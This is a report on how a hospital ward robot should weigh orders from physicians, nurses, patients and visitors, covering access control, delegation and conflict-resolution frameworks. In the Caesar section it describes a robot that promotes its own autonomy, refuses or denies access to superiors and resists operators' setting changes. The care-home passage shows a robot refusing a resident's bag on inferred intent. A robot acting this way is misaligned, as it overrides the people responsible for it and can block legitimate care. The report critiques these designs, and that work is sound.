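Sending a physician's order straight to a robot removes the nurse's check, even if nobody intended that. When a physician orders a walk for a woman with a new hip, the order normally goes through a nurse, who can see if the patient has gone pale. A robot would help her up and start walking her, and the nurse might not know there was an order to question. Physicians may also rely on the check more than they realise, writing orders quickly because a nurse or pharmacist usually catches the mistakes.

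A robot generally does not know enough to judge a physician's orders. To save the leg in the Darling case, somebody had to notice cold, dark toes and a terrible smell, and understand what they meant together. A robot that second-guessed physicians would also refuse unusual orders that were correct, such as a high dose of morphine for a patient used to opioids. It could leave people in pain, or in bed when they needed to walk.

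But some of the checking is only arithmetic. About half of the nurses who obeyed Dr Smith had not noticed that the 20 mg he ordered was more than the 10 mg maximum dose. A computer could have compared the two numbers every time, and could also have found that no Dr Smith was on the staff list. Machines are probably better than tired people at these checks and much worse at the rest of the work, so it makes little sense to have a robot either simply obey the physician or judge the whole order itself.

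A robot could instead hold the task and call a nurse when something about an order seems unusual. It might do this for a dose above the maximum on the label, an order from a physician whom the hospital's system does not recognise, or an order for a patient to walk when their last blood pressure reading was low. The robot would only have to delay the task until a person who can examine the patient had checked, which is roughly what the nurse does in the first step of the morphine case. It would not have to decide that the order was wrong. If the task involves moving a patient, the robot should hold before the movement begins, because stopping halfway through a transfer is itself dangerous.

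This takes up nurses' time, and only 55% of respondents in the American survey said their workplace had enough staff for the workload. If the robot holds every third task for approval, nurses will soon approve tasks without reading them. A short list of triggers, limited to tasks that could injure someone, would keep the interruptions bearable by leaving out tasks such as delivering towels.

A less obvious risk comes from the orders that the robot accepts. Staff may come to assume that these orders must be safe because the robot has accepted them, much as some of Hofling's nurses assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. It would therefore be sensible for a nurse to confirm the start of a walk or transfer even when the robot has found nothing wrong. The nurse would check the patient, which the robot cannot do well, rather than repeat the robot's arithmetic.

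Calling a nurse also does not settle the disagreement. The nurses and pharmacists in the dofetilide case correctly objected, but the patient still received the drug. If a physician can release a robot's hold just by repeating the order, the same thing could happen again, and faster. The hold would need to last while the nurse calls the next person on the list.

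## How can a robot's permissions be tied to people's roles?

The usual method is role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles and then assigns people to those roles. A hospital decides once what nurses may have the robot do, and every nurse it hires gets those permissions. If a nurse moves to the finance office, the hospital removes the nursing role instead of revoking each permission separately. Hospitals already control access to patients' records this way, and a ward robot could use the same method, though it would have to check more than a person's role.

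### The parts of the model

David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn formalised role-based access control in 1992. It became a US national standard in 2004, and by 2010 most users in organisations of 500 or more people worked under it, according to *Role Based Access Control*, a page from the standards institute NIST. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) builds the model from a few sets and the relations between them.

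Users are people, and roles are job functions such as nurse. An operation is something the system can do, and an object is what the operation acts on. A permission pairs an operation with an object, for example "deliver" with "prescribed drug". The user assignment (UA) is a list of pairs that match users to roles. One person can have several roles, and many people can share a role. The permission assignment (PA) matches permissions to roles.

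When someone signs in, they start a session and activate some or all of their roles. Suppose a nurse comes in on her day off to see her mother, who is a patient. She holds the roles of nurse and visitor, but she should activate only the visitor role.

The decision rule for a permission p in a session s is then:

allow(s, p) = yes, if some role r active in s has (p, r) ∈ PA; otherwise no.

The robot obeys a command if at least one of the roles the person is currently using includes it. Ferreira and Lenzini (2016), in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation*, reduce this check to a single lookup. The system keeps a list of users and their active permissions, and it allows a request if the user and the requested permission are paired on the list.

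Under this rule, permissions only accumulate. Ferraiolo and colleagues leave out negative permissions, which would forbid something, so no role can cancel what another allows. A patient's refusal therefore does not fit naturally into the model as a ban on other people's commands. The hospital has to give the patient a command of her own, such as "stop", and decide separately how long its effect lasts.

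Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role has all the permissions of the roles below it. A nurse in charge, for example, would have every nurse's permissions and some extra ones. The hierarchy is a partial order, so some pairs of roles have no ranking between them. Ranking physicians above nurses would give physicians the nurse's permission to release a drug to the bedside, which would remove the nurse's check on the order. The hierarchy determines who has which permissions, but not whose instruction takes priority when two people both have permission.

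Separation of duties prevents one person from combining certain roles. The static version bars a person from holding both roles, so that nobody can both request spending and approve it. The dynamic version lets a person hold both roles but not use them in the same session. In an example from Ferraiolo and colleagues, a cashier who is also a supervisor has to close her cash drawer and leave the cashier role before she can approve corrections to the drawer.

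On a ward, the duties to separate would be ordering a walk and confirming that the patient is fit to start. Dynamic separation would not ensure this if a nurse could also prescribe, because she could order the walk in one role, sign out, and sign back in under the other to confirm it. The robot would need a rule that whoever writes an order cannot confirm it. The hospital would have to add that rule itself, because the standard only restricts combinations of roles.

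### A permission table for the ward robot

The table below is an invented example that applies the model to the robot that visited the woman with the new hip. Staff at a real hospital would disagree about many of the cells. "Yes" means people in that role may start the command. "Ask" means they may request it, but the robot waits until someone with a "Yes" in the same row agrees. "Own" means patients may use the command only for their own room or whereabouts.

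| Command | Physician | Nurse | Care worker | Patient | Visitor | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Back away | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch water | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask | Ask |
| Enter a patient's room | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own | Ask | Ask |
| Deliver a prescribed drug | Ask | Yes | Ask | Ask | No | No |
| Change a dose or time | Yes | Ask | No | Ask | No | No |
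| Change a lifting limit | Yes | Ask | Ask | Ask | No | No |
| Reveal where a patient is | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own | Ask | No |

"Stop" and "back away" form a permission tier, a group of commands open to the same set of roles. Neither should ever make the robot let go of someone it is supporting, whoever gives the command. The lifting limit applies to a particular patient and is below the manufacturer's maximum. A nurse qualified to prescribe would also get the prescriber role, so the nurse column can stay the same for other nurses.

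No role outranks all the others. The physician needs a nurse's agreement to have a drug delivered, and the nurse needs a physician's agreement to change its dose. A fixed ranking, in which the robot always obeys the person highest on a set list of roles, could not produce this table.

Four requests show how role-based permissions work. First, the visiting neighbour sees the robot rolling towards the patient's drip stand and shouts "stop". Every role has permission to stop the robot, so it stops without needing to identify him.

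The visitor then asks the robot for a glass of water. Visitors can make requests but not give it orders, so the robot sends the request to the ward's staff. The nurse who answers can find out who the water is for.

Next, the physician, who is in her office, tells the robot to take a prescribed painkiller to the bedside. Her only active role is physician, which lets her request a drug delivery but not start one. The robot therefore holds the task until a nurse agrees, so the nurse still has a chance to catch an error in her prescription, such as a missing decimal point.

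Finally, a nurse from the maternity ward asks the robot where the patient is. Nurses have a "Yes" in that row, so the robot gives her the room number. It has applied the rule correctly, but the nurse has no part in this patient's care and might be an estranged relative.

### Why the role alone is too coarse

Role-based access control checks what kind of job a person has, and the maternity nurse has the right kind. The "Own" cells raise the same problem. If the patient role includes permission to send the robot into room 14, every patient on the ward can send it there.

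One remedy is to make the roles narrower. Normen's *Access control* (2015), a fact sheet from the Norwegian health sector's code of conduct for information security, gives "Nurse in ward A7" as an example. *How to break access control in a controlled manner*, by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes a university hospital in Porto where the rules let nurses read only the records of patients in their own department. Doctors there could see every patient's record except for sensitive results such as HIV tests, and the hospital could add or remove rights for named individuals. Nurses had not yet started using the system, so the department rule had not been tested on a busy ward. Either arrangement would stop the maternity nurse, even on an evening when the ward had asked her to help.

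Norway's official approach, decision-based access, works better for that evening. Under Direktoratet for e-helse's *EPJ standard* (2019), a technical standard for electronic patient records from the country's e-health directorate, a role gives a person only potential rights. These rights take effect when someone records a decision about a patient's care that involves the person, and they end when the task does.

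In the standard's example, a surgeon decides that a patient should have a check-up a year after an operation, and records the decision along with the information the check-up will need. A year later, a different doctor opens the record and states that he is carrying out the check-up. The surgeon's decision gives the doctor access, and the system logs which decision he relied on. If the patient has blocked part of the record, the doctor sees a warning and must get consent before reading that part. The directorate chose this approach because authorising each member of staff by hand would be too slow to be safe, and giving everyone permanent access would expose most patients' records to most staff.

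The robot would treat the physician's order for a walk as the recorded decision that lets the ward's nurses start a walk with this patient. That permission would end with the walk. The robot would not tell the maternity nurse where the patient was unless the ward had recorded that the nurse was helping.

This depends on hospitals keeping the potential rights narrow, and Norwegian hospitals have not always done so. Riksrevisjonen, the country's auditor general, found that St. Olavs Hospital gave many employees and roles very broad access across physical and mental health care. None of the hospital trusts it examined had a routine for ending access when staff moved to another workplace within the trust, and at several, employees had access they did not know about. A robot that took its permissions from such a system could still accept commands from staff long after they had left the ward.

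Attribute-based rules go further and add facts about the patient, the place, the time and the task. A rule for starting a walk might be:

allow = the role includes the command, and the person is caring for this patient, and she is at the bedside, and the order is still current.

Permissions can also depend on the patient's condition. The table lets patients ask for water, but if a patient's record shows that she needs thickened drinks, the robot should hold the request and call a nurse. Permissions can depend on location too. Narasimman and Alsmadi (2020), in *RBAC for Healthcare-Infrastructure and data storage*, describe an earlier model in which a person can use a role only while physically in a certain place. That would suit a walking robot well, because a nurse who has to be at the bedside to start it will probably look at the patient.

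In Narasimman and Alsmadi's example policies, which cover computer servers and data, one rule that refuses a request outweighs any rule that allows it. That is sensible for drugs, but every added condition is another thing that can be wrong. If the battery in a nurse's location tag is flat, the robot will refuse her even when she is standing in front of it. NIST describes attribute-based control as easy to set up but sometimes complex to manage. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis that drew on audit data, observation and interviews, similarly concluded that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules, so access has to adapt to the care process. A hospital would do better to save the extra conditions for commands that move a patient, involve a drug or reveal information.

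Time limits on permissions need particular care with a robot. A records system can log a nurse out as soon as her shift ends. But if a robot is supporting a patient in the corridor at that moment, the nurse's permission has to last until the robot has brought the patient safely to a chair.

### Standing in for absent staff

Delegation lets one person temporarily pass a permission to another. Ferreira and Lenzini describe a case in which a patient, Rachel, gets a positive HIV test while her doctor, John, is travelling. His assistant, Michel, is allowed to put his patients in touch with a substitute, Dr Mario, who will need to read the result. So Dr John gives Michel the right to pass the reading permission on to Dr Mario, although Michel cannot read the result herself.

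A person who delegates a permission can either grant it and keep it as well, or transfer it and lose it until she takes it back. A grant would be better for a ward nurse going on her break, because if she transferred the right to start the walk, the robot might not accept her command when she returned.

Ferreira and Lenzini also require that nobody starts out with the right to delegate a permission they do not hold. If a doctor leaves without naming a substitute, the hospital's manager cannot appoint one, because the manager has no right to read the patient's record. Ferreira and Lenzini therefore let the manager delegate through break-glass access, an emergency override with a warning, a log entry and a later review.

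In their example, Dr Mario can go on reading until Michel revokes the permission, which she might forget to do. For the robot, a delegation should name the patient and the task and expire automatically, perhaps after half an hour. The Norwegian standard has a simpler arrangement for small practices. A doctor who sees a colleague's patient gets access by recording that the regular doctor is away, unless the patient has objected. This relies on the stand-in's honesty, but it works when the absent doctor has made no arrangements.

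### How the robot learns who is speaking

Role-based permissions work only if the robot correctly identifies who is giving the command. If it mistakes a visitor for a nurse, it will give the visitor a nurse's permissions. Normen separates authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what that person may do.

A badge, like the ones that open Moxi's drawers in Delaware, is quick and works for someone wearing gloves, but it doesn't confirm who is carrying it. Staff are less likely to use someone else's password by accident, but logging in is slow, and a nurse who walks away from the robot's screen may leave her session open for the next person. Face recognition works less well on people wearing masks and requires the hospital to store images of patients' and perhaps visitors' faces. Voice recognition would suit a patient who cannot reach a screen, but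 wards are noisy, and some illnesses change a person's voice or take it away. For drugs and lifting limits, the robot should probably require two methods, such as a badge and a code.

When identification fails, the robot should treat the speaker as an unknown visitor, who can stop it, tell it to back away and make requests that need staff approval. "Stop" should never require identification, because a patient whose voice the robot cannot recognise must still be able to halt it. Being treated as a visitor will irritate a nurse with a broken badge, but she can get a colleague to approve her request.

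Shared logins are harder to deal with, because the system appears to have identified the user correctly. Akershus University Hospital in Norway follows about 6,000 patients at home through a digital service, and some of them need help to use it. According to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, the hospital cannot give helpers their own access, so they have been using the patients' logins. Their help is mostly useful, but if a helper signed in as the patient and told a robot to begin a walk, the robot would record that the patient had agreed to it.

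Agency staff can create the same problem within an hour of arriving. A nurse who comes for a single night may have no account when her shift begins, and a colleague may lend her a badge so that patients get their medicines on time. The badge gives the robot the correct role but identifies someone else, so the robot cannot check which patients she is caring for, and the log records the wrong name. Permanent staff also cause difficulties because they often change roles and departments in a complex hospital, as Ferreira and colleagues found in Porto. The nurse in charge could issue a temporary badge at handover that expires with the shift, but staff will keep borrowing badges if that is quicker.

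### What little research there is on robots

Most of these ideas come from work on computer records. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) describes research on access control for robots in homes as "currently quite limited", and its experiment shows why access control matters. The researchers showed 176 people an online video in which a family healthcare robot tells a user to take medication at 4 pm, although the user remembers the time as 5 pm. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants said they would take it at 4 pm and 53 said 5 pm.

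Thirty-five participants thought somebody else, such as a partner or child, had most likely changed the robot's information. Twelve of them would still have followed the robot. Nearly all 35 had seen a version in which the robot explained itself with system records that mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. This explanation made people more likely to suspect somebody else's edit, but it had no statistically significant effect on when they would take the medication. The participants were watching a fictional user, not taking medication themselves, so the exact proportions mean little. Even so, a hospital has to control who can change a dose or time, because it should not count on patients to notice when the wrong person has changed it.

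Work on robots that give tasks to each other may provide another part of the answer. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) separates the authority to request a task, the authority to execute it, and the authority to override another robot's schedule. A fourth kind covers whether the system must record the exchange. When a delivery robot asks a second robot to open a secure door, the second robot still checks its own rules and may refuse. If the second robot asks a third for help, the first gains no right to direct the third.

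Qin and colleagues tested the design in a simulation with fleets of 4 to 16 robots, and no patients or nurses gave the robots orders. In the main test, the design averaged about one conflict over authority per run, compared with nearly four under a central controller and eight when each robot consisted of several separate software agents. The researchers built both rival designs themselves, which they call the most important limitation of their evaluation.

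The separation also applies well to people. In the ward table, it is the difference between "Ask" and "Yes", and it lets a physician request a drug delivery without being able to force one through. The test results do not apply to people, because the simulated robots always identified the requester correctly, received every message accurately and never used another's badge.

The rule for withdrawing authority would also need to change. In Qin and colleagues' design, a withdrawal takes effect at the next request and does not interrupt a task already under way. That is reasonable when a nurse's shift ends during a walk. But if the patient says halfway down the corridor that she wants to stop, the robot has to stop right away and help her sit down.

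## What should the robot do when two authorised people disagree?

If waiting is safe, the robot should usually wait and call someone with authority over the point in dispute. This takes staff time, so researchers have looked for ways to let a robot settle more disagreements itself. It could follow the higher-ranking person, follow whoever has authority over the subject, or weigh the reasons on each side. These methods give different results for the woman with the new hip. Her physician has ordered a walk, her nurse has told the robot to wait, and she has told it to leave.

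### The same walk under four methods

A fixed ranking of roles is fast and predictable, but the higher-ranked person may have older information. Suppose a physician orders a walk at nine in the morning, when the patient looks well. By three, the nurse sees that the patient is faint and objects, but the robot starts the walk because physicians outrank nurses. The physician would probably cancel the order if she could see the patient, but she does not know that anyone has objected.

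The ranking doesn't account for when each person last saw the patient. Having the robot follow the most recent instruction would fix this case, but two members of staff who disagreed could then keep overriding each other's instructions.

A ranking also cannot resolve a disagreement between people of the same rank. *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (Stegner, Porfirio and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional evening based on fieldwork in assisted living. One caregiver has told the robot to empty residents' bins at bedtime. In one room, a second caregiver is helping a resident sort her post, most of which is going in the bin, and asks the robot to come back later. The robot should clearly wait, but it cannot infer that from the caregivers' job titles.

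Dividing authority by subject works better in both cases. The caregiver in the room decides when that bin is free. On the ward, the physician decides whether the patient may walk, the nurse decides whether she is fit to start now, and the patient decides whether to take part. The physician's order therefore stays valid, but the walk does not start and the robot backs away from the bed. The neighbour's request for water goes to the staff, and the robot can leave for the administrator's job at a quarter past three. Most of the conflict disappears because the instructions were about different things, and a permission table already divides much of the authority this way.

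Dividing authority by subject fails when two people have authority over the same subject, or disagree about what the subject is. Suppose the physician says at the bedside that the patient always looks pale and risks a blood clot by staying in bed. The nurse thinks they are arguing about timing, which he decides, while the physician thinks they are arguing about treatment, which she decides.

A robot that weighed reasons would compare the risk of a clot with the risk of a faint. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2018) proposed a "moral council" inside the machine, in which a software avatar argues for each person's concerns. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the software first checks how the arguments affect one another, which may settle the disagreement. If not, it combines the rules and expertise of everyone involved. Only if that also fails does it use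 context-sensitive rules about whose view takes precedence, so the hardest cases are still decided by a kind of ranking. The robot also has to know each person's reasons, and a busy nurse may just say "wait" without giving one.

Current AI models are not very good at this sort of weighing. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models control a simulated household robot through 750 scored episodes. All the frontier models did worst in the episodes about managing several people, especially when they had to reconcile competing requests. The researchers designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome, so real disagreements on a ward are probably harder.

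Telling a model which value to prioritise may not help much. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models on more than 8,000 household scenes in which each possible action favoured a different value. The models tended to choose safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told them to prioritise a value that went against their usual preferences, they chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. A robot using such a model might often fail to put patients' privacy first, even when the hospital had instructed it to.

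*COMMET* (2025) covers a home robot that a second person interrupts during a task. A language model chooses what the robot should do based on the user's past preferences and the level of emergency. That is reasonable in a home with one main user, but on a ward somebody would first have to decide whose preferences the robot should learn.

The remaining method is to pause the task while a person decides. The robot stays clear of the bed, tells the physician and the nurse what each has said, and asks them to settle it. If they cannot, it calls the nurse in charge. This is slow, and it favours whoever wants a delay. If the dispute is about the walk, the patient may have to stay in bed an hour longer, but if it is about a painkiller, she spends that hour in pain. The hospital therefore has to decide how long the robot may pause each task before it calls the next person. If the patient is already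 halfway out of bed, the robot must bring her to a safe position before it pauses.

Dividing authority by subject works well with pausing a disputed task, because the division removes most apparent conflicts, so staff have fewer to settle.

### Caesar, and a robot that promotes itself

*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar et al., 2022) combines several of these methods in a framework called Caesar, for robots that make decisions together with people and other robots. One of its examples is a care home where doctors prescribe medicines, and nurses and robots make sure patients get them. Somebody there might ask a nurse-robot to increase a patient's dose.

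The robot first checks a request to change a dose against its built-in norms, such as "do not cause harm". If the new dose is above the permitted limit, the robot refuses immediately. Otherwise, it checks its safety, security and privacy settings, which include whether the sender is authorised to change doses. A request from someone who is not medical staff fails this check. The robot then estimates how much to trust the sender, based mainly on the sender's place in the hierarchy and partly on their past dealings. Its decision-making component uses all three results to accept or reject the request.

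A robot may still consider a request that fails the authorisation check. Frasheri and colleagues imagine a nurse or an intern asking to take over a procedure that a senior doctor would normally do, when the patient will die if nobody acts. The robot detects that allowing this would break its settings, then weighs the breach against the chance of saving the patient.

Caesar is less helpful when the physician and the nurse disagree about the walk. Both are authorised, and neither instruction obviously breaks a norm, so the result may depend on trust. Since trust comes mainly from rank, the robot could follow the physician's outdated order. Past dealings are not a much better guide, because an agency nurse on her first night has no history with the robot, even if she is the only person looking at the patient. Frasheri and colleagues leave open how the robot should combine conflicting ethical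 views.

The most doubtful part is what the robot does after a request fails. A robot with a fixed level of autonomy halts until an eligible supervisor arrives. A robot that can change its autonomy may raise its own rank, for example from subordinate to peer, and try to resolve the problem alone. If it judges a superior to be unethical, it may refuse the command, steer the negotiation, deny access or call security.

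A hospital can permit every robot to refuse orders and call for help without promoting it above the person in charge. Promotion would also let the robot act against that person. This could help if someone with a stolen badge ordered a fatal dose, because an impostor could still give the injection by hand if the robot only halted. But the robot's judgment may be wrong. It could mistake a high but correct dose of morphine for poisoning and deny the physician access to the drug.

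The robot's norms can also be corrupted. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield reports that changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one. People nearby would then need a way to stop the robot without its agreement. In Caesar, even an operator's request to change the robot's settings goes through the robot's decision process, and the robot may refuse. An emergency stop should bypass that process and work for anyone. A robot can be allowed to refuse or hold off on a superior's order without also being allowed to go beyond what the superior wants.

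Frasheri and colleagues simulated five cars at a junction, running each scenario 800 times. They did not build the care-home robot. A car that falsely claimed priority arrived sooner on average and delayed the others, including a car with real priority. The cars had no working trust check, so the simulation shows that false claims cause problems, but not that Caesar solves them.

### Giving each reason a number

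*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact method for weighing reasons. It treats each reason and each of the robot's options as an argument with a base score between 0 and 1. Arguments can support or attack one another, which changes their final strength. The robot chooses the option with the highest final strength.

For an argument with base score τ, the method first calculates E, the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers. The final strength σ is then:

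σ = τ − τ × E² / (1 + E²), if E is zero or negative

σ = τ + (1 − τ) × E² / (1 + E²), if E is positive

Suppose the option "start the walk" has a base score of 0.5. The physician's reason supports it with a strength of 0.6, and the nurse's worry attacks it with a strength of 0.8. E, the support minus the attack, is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and E² is 0.04. The option's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.04/1.04, or about 0.48. If a low blood pressure reading adds another attack of 0.5, E falls to −0.7 and the option's final strength falls to about 0.34.

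Civit and colleagues apply the method to a robot that tests older people for frailty. A caregiver wants to repeat failed tests because the robot sometimes measures badly and people deserve a second chance. The care recipient does not want to repeat them because she is short of time. Every base score is 0.5. The caregiver has two reasons and the care recipient has one, so "repeat" scores 0.6 and "do not repeat" scores 0.4. Then the care recipient loses her balance. The robot adds the risk of falling as a reason against repeating, with a strength of 0.6 after support from the observation. "Do not repeat" now scores 0.505 and "repeat" scores 0.495.

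The patient won by a very narrow margin, even though she had just nearly fallen. If the caregiver had added a third reason with a score of 0.5, such as that the patient may be in poor condition, "repeat" would have risen to about 0.57 and the robot would have asked her to do the test again. Adding up reasons this way favours the person who gives more of them, even if two express the same worry. Civit and colleagues suggest that a future version could include a safety layer to detect users who manipulate the result.

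They also ran every combination of arguments in which the caregiver wants to repeat a test and the care recipient does not. With the fall risk active and all base scores at 0.5, the robot chose to repeat the test in 11.7% of 245,760 combinations. The robot can therefore repeat a test despite both a refusal and a fall warning. The figure does not predict how often this would happen in a clinic, because the combinations are not patients. A higher base score for the fall risk makes the robot more cautious.

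So the robot's decision depends a lot on who sets the base scores. In another example, the caregiver gives a score of 0.9 to the number of patients waiting, and the care recipient gives 0.7 to her wish for an accurate result. The robot decides not to repeat the tests. When some patients cancel, the caregiver lowers the 0.9 to 0.6, and this change alone makes the robot decide to repeat them.

Civit and colleagues consider giving higher scores to caregivers' health-related arguments because caregivers have more expertise, but warn that this could reduce care recipients' autonomy. If a hospital scored each physician's reason at 0.9 and each patient's at 0.3, a patient would need three reasons to match one of a physician's. This is close to a fixed ranking of roles, but harder for patients and staff to notice than an explicit list.

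The method has not been tried in a real-world conflict. It may be more useful for showing a nurse or physician the reasons on each side than for choosing a side. Staff could see which argument changed the result and object if its score looked wrong, but the current version does not generate explanations.

### Five tests before accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, start from whether a robot should accept a command at all. They propose five tests:

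1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do the task?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: can it do the task right now?
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Permissibility: would the task break a norm?

The physician has the right role, and the order for a walk passes the tests of knowledge and capacity, though time is tight because the robot has the administrator's job in 15 minutes. The decision therefore depends on whether the walk is permissible, which depends on whether the robot has any sign that the patient is faint.

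In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) illustrate the role test with a care home resident who asks a robot to come and help in her room. The robot goes, although it was supposed to stay available in the common area, and they count this as a mistake. But a robot that only refused would leave the resident without help, so it should at least call a caregiver.

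The tests do not resolve a conflict between two people who both pass them. In Briggs and Scheutz's prototype, the robot must do something if at least one of its roles obliges it to, and a supervisor's wish normally creates such an obligation. If the physician and the nurse are both supervisors, the robot is obliged both to start the walk and to wait. Its safety rule can resolve this conflict, because the robot may decline anything that could possibly harm someone. Taken literally, though, that rule would let the robot decline every walk with a patient four days after a hip operation, since any walk could end in a fall. A hospital would need to specify which signs of danger justify declining.

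The prototype also accepts reassurance. In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot to walk forward when there was no support ahead, and it refused because this was unsafe. The person said, "I will catch you", and the robot agreed to walk. Relying on that promise was fine because only the robot could fall and the person was there to catch it. If a physician told the ward robot by phone that the nurse would catch the patient, she would be making a promise that the nurse had to keep, and the patient could fall.

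A robot's refusals can influence people even when little is at stake. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot protested when participants told it to knock over a red tower of drinks cans. Roughly a third to a half of them ended the task before the robot reached its limit on refusals. A nurse might similarly give up on a correct instruction because a robot objected, so the robot should give a reason that the nurse can check.

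### Which refusals may a person override?

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to override some of a robot's refusals but not others.

| Why the robot refuses | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| It cannot do the task | No |
| The task is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| The task is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
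| The task is unsafe for the robot | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The task is inefficient, for example because the robot has more important work | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user has to show that they have the authority and accept liability. If the refusal was on ethical or legal grounds, they also have to argue the point with the robot.

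The safety rows are based on the principle that people may accept risks for themselves but not for bystanders, who have not agreed to them. In one example, a patient asks a nurse-robot for water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The robot goes to the second patient, and the first cannot overrule it. Slavkovik and colleagues are less consistent about risks to the user. Their table would let a blind person overrule a robot guide dog that refuses to cross in front of a car running a red light, but they say the person should not be able to do so.

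Suppose the ward robot refuses to start the walk because the patient's blood pressure is low, and the nurse says, "I accept the risk." The nurse is the user because he gave the command. The patient is one of the "other people" in the surroundings, and because she is the one who would fall, the nurse cannot override the refusal. That seems right, since he cannot accept the risk of a broken hip on her behalf.

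But the same row would block much ordinary care, because nearly every treatment puts the risk on someone other than the person who orders it. In Slavkovik and colleagues' own example of a user accepting a risk, a surgeon wants to take a dangerous approach that a robot has refused, but it is the patient who might die.

The table needs to distinguish the person giving the command from the person who might get hurt, and show whether the second person has agreed. If the patient wants to try a few steps and the nurse judges this reasonable and stays beside her, the robot could go ahead. If the patient has not agreed, the nurse's acceptance of liability only affects who is held responsible if the patient falls.

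The row for illegal tasks has a similar gap. A nurse who accepted liability could apparently make the robot tell the neighbour what is wrong with the patient. The patient would lose her privacy even if the nurse faced the legal consequences. A hospital would do better to treat this disclosure like a physical risk to another person and not allow the override.

### When a staff rule meets a resident's request

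Sometimes one side of the disagreement is not in the room. Staff made a rule weeks ago, and a resident wants something now.

In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) worked through such a case for a competition. Mohammed, a resident with breathing problems and depression, misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to bring his bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, so the robot offers him nearby chewing gum instead. He insists on the bag.

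Their robot follows five steps, modelled on the way guide dogs learn to disobey unsafe commands. It starts with standing objectives, such as residents' health. It then works out that Mohammed wants to relax and, from his insistence, that he plans to do so by smoking. It checks this plan against its standing objectives and finds a conflict. Finally, it tries to resolve the conflict by refusing to fetch the bag and suggesting meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

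The weak step is working out what Mohammed plans to do with the bag. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that it might hold a phone that he wants to use to relax. People also tend to insist when somebody will not bring them their own things, so his insistence is poor evidence of his plan. Having the bag does not break the home's rule against smoking. The robot could ask what he needs from it, or bring it and tell staff if he lights a cigarette. Paster and colleagues also say that their framework assumes Mohammed shares the goal of protecting his health, and gives no explicit guidance for several users with conflicting aims.

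A standing instruction from a doctor is more specific than a house rule. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two contributors to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. The doctor may have told the robot to contact her if the patient starts drinking heavily, because the drinking could be a sign of depression or interact dangerously with his medicines. The Andersons say that the robot should then contact the doctor and not bring the wine.

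The doctor in the example has only asked the robot to report heavy drinking, which does not by itself give it authority to stop the drinking. If the wine could interact dangerously with tonight's tablets, it makes sense for the robot to withhold the wine while somebody checks. If the doctor is worried about his mood, the robot could bring the wine and still report it. The doctor should therefore say whether she wants the robot to report the drinking or stop it, and why. She should also set a date to review the instruction, because it can become outdated, as the order for the walk did.

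Another contributor, the philosopher Erica Neely, thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. A robot that serves as an extra pair of hands should bring the wine, as a grabbing tool would. A robot that the patient has accepted as a guardian of his health should probably refuse, because he has agreed in advance to some interference. But Neely adds that patients may withdraw from treatment, and that in palliative care the wine's effect on his health might hardly matter. The patient should therefore be able, when sober, to change what he agreed to.

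The case for following staff rules over a resident's wishes is stronger when the rules protect someone else. In another scenario from Stegner and colleagues, a resident falls just as a caregiver is due to help a second resident shower. The second resident gets anxious when her routine changes, so the caregiver sends the robot to explain that there has been an emergency. The resident wants to know who had the accident, but the robot should not tell her, even if she insists, because the information is about another resident's health. Stegner and colleagues suggest giving different groups different levels of access. Residents, for example, might see an anonymised version of the robot's schedule.

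The same scenario includes a conflict over the robot's time. The robot is refilling residents' water on its afternoon round when the urgent message comes in. If it takes tasks in the order they arrive, it will finish the water first and leave the anxious resident waiting with no explanation. Stegner and colleagues suggest scheduling software that can postpone or drop less urgent tasks, and a screen where staff can settle conflicts the software cannot resolve.

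This works only if staff are honest about what is urgent. A caregiver who marks every task as urgent will get faster service at other people's expense, as happened with the car that gave false information in the Caesar simulation. Someone also needs to follow up interrupted tasks. If the robot interrupts the water round to deliver the message, it should tell staff which residents it has not reached, or some may have no fresh water until the next afternoon.

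## Who may override the permissions in an emergency?

Most hospital record systems let doctors and nurses override the permissions themselves and open a record that their role does not cover, as long as they accept a warning, give a reason and know that somebody may check afterwards. Hospitals call this break-glass access, after the glass that people break to reach a fire extinguisher. It works tolerably well for information, but robots need different rules because a later check cannot undo lifting a patient or giving a dose of medicine.

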